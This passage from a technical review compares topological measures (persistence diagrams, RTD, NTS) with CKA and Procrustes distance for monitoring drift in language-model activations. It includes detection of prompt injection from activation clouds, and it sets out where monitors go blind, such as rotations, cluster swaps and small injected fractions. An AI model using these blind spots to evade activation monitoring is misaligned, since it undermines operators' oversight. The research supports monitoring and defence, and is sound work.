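| 8 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 16, 24 and 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column measures a different task, because the linear classifiers labelled one activation vector at a time, while the topological classifier labelled a cloud of 4,096 vectors that were either all ordinary or all injected.

Labelling a cloud is far easier than labelling a single prompt. Suppose the average of some measurement differs between the two kinds of prompt by a tenth of a standard deviation. On a single prompt, the best threshold would be right about 52% of the time. Averaging over 4,096 independent prompts shrinks the random variation by a factor of 64, so the same threshold would be right more than 99.9% of the time. For a fair comparison, the linear classifiers should label clouds too. Even the weakest, which is right on 87% of single prompts, would almost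 certainly label every cloud correctly by a majority vote of its points.

Fay and colleagues' subsamples also overlap heavily, so the test clouds were not new data. They trained the classifier on 70% of the clouds. If the examples divide evenly between the two kinds, more than 99% of the points in a typical test cloud would also have appeared in at least one training cloud. The perfect scores show that these two collections of prompts differ, but they don't measure how well the classifier would do on new prompts or a new kind of attack.

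Smaller clouds also work, at least in the later layers. With 30 clouds of each kind and 100 points per cloud, classification at layers 16 and 32 of Mistral was still perfect.

An operator who wants to block attacks needs to know which prompt carries one, and a cloud-level method cannot identify it. Abdelnabi and colleagues' detector classifies single prompts by applying a logistic regression to the change in the last token's vector when the model processes the retrieved document. At the best layer of each of the six models, its AUC was at least 0.994, even though the test set included kinds of attack absent from its training data. At the first layer, its AUC was only 0.62 to 0.83.

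Cloud-level detection is suited instead to noticing that traffic as a whole has changed when no single prompt looks unusual. Real attacks, however, would rarely make up a whole cloud. If 1% of prompts carried an injection, a cloud of 4,096 prompts would contain about 41 injected ones. If each of those widened its gap by 10%, the mean H0 death would rise by only about 0.1%.

Shifts in image data are harder to detect when they affect only some of the images. With 200 images, the best method that Rabanser and colleagues tested detected 70% of shifts that affected every image but only 28% of those that affected a tenth of the images. With 1,000 images, the figures were 84% and 54%. The researchers suggest using outlier detection instead when the affected fraction is this small.

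Yang's distance requires only reference windows from a normal period, whereas Fay and colleagues' classifier requires labelled examples of both conditions. The classifier therefore recognises a known kind of change and would have to be retrained to recognise another.

### Why H0 comes first in both studies

The finite H0 deaths are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, so both leading features measure gaps between neighbouring points and can be computed without homology software.

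Loops may still have carried information. Before training their classifier, Fay and colleagues discarded any statistic whose correlation with one they had already kept was above 0.5. In Mistral, this left between 4 and 9 of the 41 statistics, depending on the layer. The mean H0 death came first in a large group of correlated statistics, some of them from H1, so they kept it and discarded the rest. If they had selected in a different order, an H1 statistic might have topped the ranking. The number of loops also ranked high in several layers.

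The H0 result means that a monitor relying on the raw mean could be detecting little more than longer vectors. Dividing each cloud's distances by their median before computing the diagrams would rule that out.

### What this says about changed weights

Neither study changed the weights between the point clouds it compared, so neither measured representational drift. Together they show that diagrams can respond to real differences between sets of activations or embeddings. Fine-tuning could move the points quite differently, and the evidence on that comes from studies with a fixed probe set, such as the one by Malhotra and colleagues. Yang's method may not respond to an update. If the embedding model is separate from the deployed model, retraining the deployed model leaves every vector in the stream unchanged.

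An operator could still use the contrast between ordinary and injected prompts to monitor changes in the weights. They could put a few hundred prompts of each kind in the probe set and recompute the distance between the two diagrams at every checkpoint. If the distance shrank sharply after an update, the model might have begun to represent the two kinds of prompt more similarly, and any detector that relies on the difference would need retesting.

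## Does persistence detect drift that simpler measures miss?

Nobody appears to have shown that persistence diagrams catch language-model drift that simpler measures would miss at the same false-alarm rate. On a fixed probe set, the simpler measures have an advantage because they compare each prompt's old vector with its new one. The topological methods that compete best with them use this pairing too.

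### The main rivals

Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the old and new activations, with one row per prompt, after subtracting each column's mean. The most popular way to compare them is probably centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one cloud is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no coordinate of $X$ correlates with any coordinate of $Y$. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used it to compare four language models before and after fine-tuning, and found the largest changes in the later layers.

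Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection $Q$:

$$\min_{Q} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\, \lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_*}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values, so a program can compute the distance without searching through rotations. Researchers often scale both clouds to a norm of 1 first, so the distance ranges from 0 to about 1.41.

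A third approach, which neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis (RSA), correlates the above-diagonal entries of the two distance matrices. With a rank correlation, only the order of the distances matters.

All these measures ignore a shift of the whole cloud, and they differ in what else they ignore:

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Prompts exchanging points | General linear map |
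|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis | Ignores | Ignores | Registers | Ignores |
| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Registers | Registers |
| Procrustes, clouds scaled to norm 1 | Ignores | Ignores | Registers | Registers |
| Procrustes, unscaled | Ignores | Registers | Registers | Registers |
| Correlation of Euclidean distances | Ignores | Ignores | Registers | Registers |
| Representation topology divergence | Ignores | Ignores | Registers | Registers |
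| Bottleneck and Wasserstein | Ignores | Registers | Ignores | Registers |

"Registers" means that the change usually affects the score, though there are exceptions.

Canonical correlation analysis finds combinations of coordinates in one cloud that correlate with combinations in the other. With a small probe set, it can't detect drift. For almost any two sets of 250 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, some invertible linear map takes one set exactly onto the other. The measure does not change under such maps, so it gives perfect agreement however much the activations have drifted. Practical versions avoid this by first discarding the directions in which the cloud varies least.

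### A topological measure that keeps the pairing

Representation topology divergence (RTD) measures whether the same prompts connect at the same thresholds in both clouds. *Representation Topology Divergence* (Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced it because separate persistence diagrams for the two clouds don't show where in the clouds their features lie.

The program divides each distance matrix by its own 90th percentile, which removes uniform growth. It then builds a third matrix from the smaller of the two distances for each pair of prompts. The graph for this matrix joins two prompts as soon as they are close in either cloud, so it always contains the graph for each cloud.

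The program next compares the first cloud with this combined graph by building a larger distance matrix that includes every prompt twice, once with the first cloud's distances and once with the smaller distances. Extra links of length zero cancel the features they share, so the remaining bars represent their differences. RTD is the total length of these bars. The result depends on which cloud comes first, so the program repeats the calculation with the clouds swapped and averages the two results. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, the usual settings also average over 10 random subsets of 500 inputs.

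An earlier section described a probe set whose cooking, chemistry and weapons prompts form tight clusters at 0, 10 and 30 along a line. Fine-tuning then swaps the chemistry and weapons clusters. The diagrams stay the same, but the distances between the named clusters do not:

| Pair of clusters | Before | After | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and chemistry | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Chemistry and weapons | 20 | 20 | 20 |
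| Cooking and weapons | 30 | 10 | 10 |

In the old cloud, the weapons cluster joins the other two at threshold 20. In the combined graph, all three are connected at 10. RTD therefore has a bar from 10 to 20, and the swap no longer goes unnoticed. (Rescaling by the 90th percentile, which is 30 in both clouds, would shorten this bar from 10 to 0.33.)

Barannikov and colleagues prove that when the divergence is zero, the features of both clouds appear at the same thresholds and in the same places. The distances between points can still differ. For example, bending the row of three points into a right angle gives a divergence of zero before rescaling, because the two short edges connect the points in both clouds and no loop ever forms.

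*RTD-Lite* (2025) is a faster version that tracks only connected components. It needs no homology software, because the divergence is a difference between two spanning trees:

$$\text{RTD-lite}(X, Y) = \mathrm{MST}(D_X) - \mathrm{MST}\big(\min(D_X, D_Y)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{MST}$ is the total length of the minimum spanning tree. For the swap, this is 30 − 20 = 10.

### Three changes compared

The swap doesn't show that an operator needs topology, since any measure that uses the pairing can register it. The table compares the swap with two other changes:

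- **Split:** 250 prompts form two tight groups of 125 that are 100 apart. Then 25 prompts in one group move 5 sideways together.
- **Ring:** Twelve points in a straight row, each 1 from the next, bend into a regular ring with sides of length 1.

| Measure | Swap | Split | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA (1 means no change) | 0.02 | 0.9999996 | 0.44 |
| Correlation of distances (1 means no change) | 0.33 | 0.9997 | 0.55 |
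| Procrustes, scaled (0 means no change) | 1.31 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| RTD-lite, unscaled, average of both directions | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Bottleneck, H0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Bottleneck, H1 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Largest change in a distance | 20 | 5 | 10 |

CKA barely responds to the split because the gap of 100 between the two groups accounts for nearly all the variance. It is also insensitive to small changes in general. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) proves that, for a small disturbance, the fall in CKA is at most proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, so halving the disturbance divides this limit by four. The H0 distance for the split only halves, from 2.5 to 1.25, if the 25 prompts move half as far. This is the best case for persistence over CKA, and it could matter if those 25 prompts were the harmful ones. But a simpler measure, the largest change in the distance between any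 two prompts, also reveals the split.

The ring is the only one of the three changes that needs H1. Every edge of the spanning tree keeps its length, so H0 and RTD-lite stay at zero. The full RTD also counts loops, so it would register the ring. CKA registers it clearly too, because the ends of the row have moved next to each other. If the points were not paired, CKA could not be used, and H1 would have an advantage over measures of spacing.

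Unscaled Procrustes distance can't be zero when the diagrams differ. After the best rotation, the distance between two points changes by at most the sum of how far each point remains from its counterpart. That sum, and therefore the bottleneck distance, is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the Procrustes distance. As with the direct check of the distance matrix, this doesn't make Procrustes the better alarm, since harmless updates may change it more. Raju found that it often raised false alarms.

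### Tests on networks with known differences

Barannikov and colleagues compared a single cluster of points with versions divided into 2 to 12 clusters, and expected the difference to grow with the number of clusters. RTD ranked the versions in that order, with a rank correlation of 1.0, compared with 0.23 for CKA. On trained networks, RTD tracked disagreements between two networks' predictions more closely than CKA did, but CKA tracked differences in error rate more closely in most tests.

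A broader comparison came from Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures. It has six tests:

- Two check whether a measure follows differences in the accuracy or the outputs of models trained with different random seeds.
- Three check whether it can recognise models trained with random labels, misleading shortcuts or altered training data, even though seeds also vary within each group.
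- One checks whether layers that are farther apart in a network get lower similarity scores.

The table shows results for BERT, a text encoder, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Higher values are better. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other three measure how well the scores separate pairs of models trained alike from pairs trained differently, where 1 means perfect separation.

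| Test | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Shared neighbours | RTD | IMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Altered data | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

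"Shared neighbours" is the overlap between each input's 10 nearest neighbours in the two clouds. IMD (multi-scale intrinsic distance), the benchmark's other topological measure, compares how heat would spread through a neighbour graph and doesn't use persistence. The benchmark computes RSA from correlations between vectors instead of Euclidean distances, so a rotation can change the result.

RTD was behind CKA on four of the six tests and only slightly ahead on the other two. CKA ranked first across all the language experiments. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that topological measures generally did worse than measures based on alignment, similarity matrices or neighbours.

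RTD did well in other domains. It perfectly separated the random-label and shortcut groups for one image classifier, and on one graph network it scored 1.00 for altered training data, the highest of all 24 measures. CKA's lead also depended on the domain, since it ranked eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

ReSi doesn't settle the question for a drift monitor, because it includes neither bottleneck nor Wasserstein distances and compares separately trained models instead of successive checkpoints of one model. But the three tests with groups resemble monitoring in one respect, since a measure has to distinguish a systematic difference from ordinary variation between training runs.

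A more recent result on the same benchmark suggests that looking at several scales can help without homology. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) rewrites CKA in terms of a random walk between inputs. Taking several steps of the walk instead of one brings in indirect connections between inputs. This family of measures, which also includes versions that combine several layers, achieved the best results so far at tracking accuracy and outputs in language and vision.

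### Convolutional networks and brains

Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of the diagrams themselves in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*. They trained 100 copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 with different random seeds. For each layer, they formed a point cloud from its activations on 1,000 test images. They then compared the layers' diagrams using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages the Wasserstein distances between the diagrams' projections onto many lines.

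The pattern of distances between layers hardly depended on the seed. A layer's distances to the other layers in its own network had a correlation of about 0.91 with its distances to the layers of another network. This is good specificity, meaning irrelevant differences have little effect.

The measure did worse on sensitivity. Purvine and colleagues compared each layer with simplified versions that kept fewer and fewer of its main directions of variation, and checked when the distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between networks trained from different seeds. How many directions they had to remove depended heavily on the layer, and they concluded that the measure failed the test. CKA had also failed in earlier work, but they didn't run the two measures side by side. A monitor for a single model could use a stricter baseline, because a harmless update probably changes a network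 less than retraining it from a new seed does.

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, blended geometry with topology instead of choosing between them. They convert each distance $d$ into

$$GT_{l,u}(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & d \le l \\ \dfrac{d - l}{u - l} & l < d < u \\ 1 & d \ge u \end{cases}$$

Setting $l = 0$ and $u$ to the largest distance keeps all the geometry, while setting them almost equal keeps little more than which inputs are neighbours. The reasoning behind $l$ and $u$ is that measurement noise dominates very small distances, and very large ones may vary between individuals without affecting what the brain or network can do.

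The study tested whether the converted matrices could be used to identify one of eight brain regions in a new person, using scans of 24 people who had each viewed 62 images. Topological and geometric settings did not differ significantly (p = 0.434), but settings that kept only the smallest distances did worse. A similar test used the layers of 10 copies of an image network, with noise added to the distances. The two kinds of setting did about equally well at low noise, but the geometric ones did better at high noise.

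Much of the detail in a distance matrix was therefore unnecessary for these tasks, but removing it didn't improve accuracy. Lin and Kriegeskorte say their results don't support replacing geometric descriptors with topological ones in general. The results also don't apply to persistence diagrams, because their matrices record which image is which and persistence diagrams lose that information.

### Comparisons on language models

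Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, point out that RTD has no upper limit, that it grows with the number of points, and that a few unusual pairs can dominate it. They also note that its two directions can differ greatly. For the split above, RTD-lite is 0 in one direction and 5 in the other. Their symmetric version compares the matrix of smaller distances with the matrix of larger ones, and its fast form gives 5 for this split whichever cloud comes first.

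They also propose normalised topological similarity (NTS), which runs from −1 to 1. One version finds the minimum spanning tree of each cloud, takes every pair of inputs joined by an edge in either tree, and computes the rank correlation between those pairs' distances in the two clouds. This is in effect RSA restricted to the edges that determine H0.

Wang and Hu tested NTS on 17 language models, using last-token vectors from the sixth layer for 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs of models outside the Llama family, which made different families hard to tell apart. NTS scores were more spread out. NTS also gave a high similarity between the Qwen family and a DeepSeek model built from Qwen by distillation (training on another model's outputs), while CKA gave a surprisingly low one.

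Preprocessing may explain part of this contrast. Wang and Hu standardised the activations before computing NTS, but don't mention doing so for CKA. If they didn't, a few coordinates with very large values could have dominated CKA but not NTS. Wang and Hu also chose the sixth layer because it separated the models best.

Even if the contrast is real, it doesn't favour NTS as a drift monitor. A score that stays high after distillation is useful for tracing a model's ancestry, but someone monitoring the model may want to know that distillation has rearranged its activations, which the low CKA would have shown.

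Other studies of language models use neighbours as a simple stand-in for topology. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 models with CKA, a global similarity measure, and adds the overlap of nearest neighbours as a "topological complement". *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models' tendency to resemble each other mostly disappears under global similarity measures but remains for shared neighbours. Local structure can therefore contain information that a global score misses, though counting shared neighbours doesn't require a persistence diagram.

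### Is it good to ignore coordinates and fine geometry?

Supporters of topological measures argue that much of what these measures ignore is irrelevant. Two networks can perform the same task with their neurons in a different order, and even with different distances between their activations. A measure that responds to every such difference will raise false alarms. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) gives an example in which CKA falls steadily as a disturbance grows, even though a linear classifier could still separate the classes.

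Ignoring coordinates also makes it possible to compare models of different widths, though CKA and RSA can do this too. Among the measures in the first table, only the unpaired diagrams can compare clouds with no matching points. For example, two models that split text into different tokens produce such clouds if each token contributes a point.

Critics reply that a monitor often needs the information that persistence diagrams discard. The diagrams miss rotations of the activations, which can break a safety classifier, but CKA and Procrustes distance miss them too. Missing a swap of two clusters is a more serious weakness because those two measures would detect it.

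Critics also argue that most topological signals reduce to the spacing between points. RTD-lite and NTS are both computed entirely from spanning trees, and the most useful features in the studies of changed inputs came from H0. The main counterexample is the loop that appears when small networks learn modular addition. The H0 diagram can't show this loop, though other measures changed along with it.

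I find the critics' case stronger for a fixed probe set, where keeping the pairing takes no extra work, than for unmatched point clouds, where CKA and Procrustes distance don't apply.

### An experiment that would separate the two positions

None of the comparisons above gives every measure the same false-alarm rate. A decisive test would start from one approved checkpoint and make, say, 100 harmless updates with different random seeds and data orders. It would set each measure's threshold so that 5 of those updates exceed it, then use a second set of harmless updates to check that the false-alarm rate stays near 5%. Every measure would use the same prompts, layers and preprocessing.

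The researchers would then add changes of known type and size to further harmless updates. Some could be direct edits to the activations, such as swapping two clusters, widening every gap by 2%, or bending a row into a ring without changing the spanning tree's edge lengths. Others should come from real training, because artificial edits may not resemble its effects. For example, harmful examples could make up 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data. With 100 trials of each change, the standard error of a detection rate would be at most 5 percentage points.

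The comparison should include the H0 and H1 diagrams, RTD, CKA, Procrustes distance, the largest change in any pairwise distance, shared neighbours and the sorted edge lengths of the spanning tree. If the edge lengths did as well as the diagrams on every realistic change, the critics would be right that the signal is the spacing between activations. Persistence would be justified if H1 detected harmful training that the edge lengths and the paired measures missed. Repeating the test with different prompts before and after each update would show how much the results depend on pairing activations from the same prompts.
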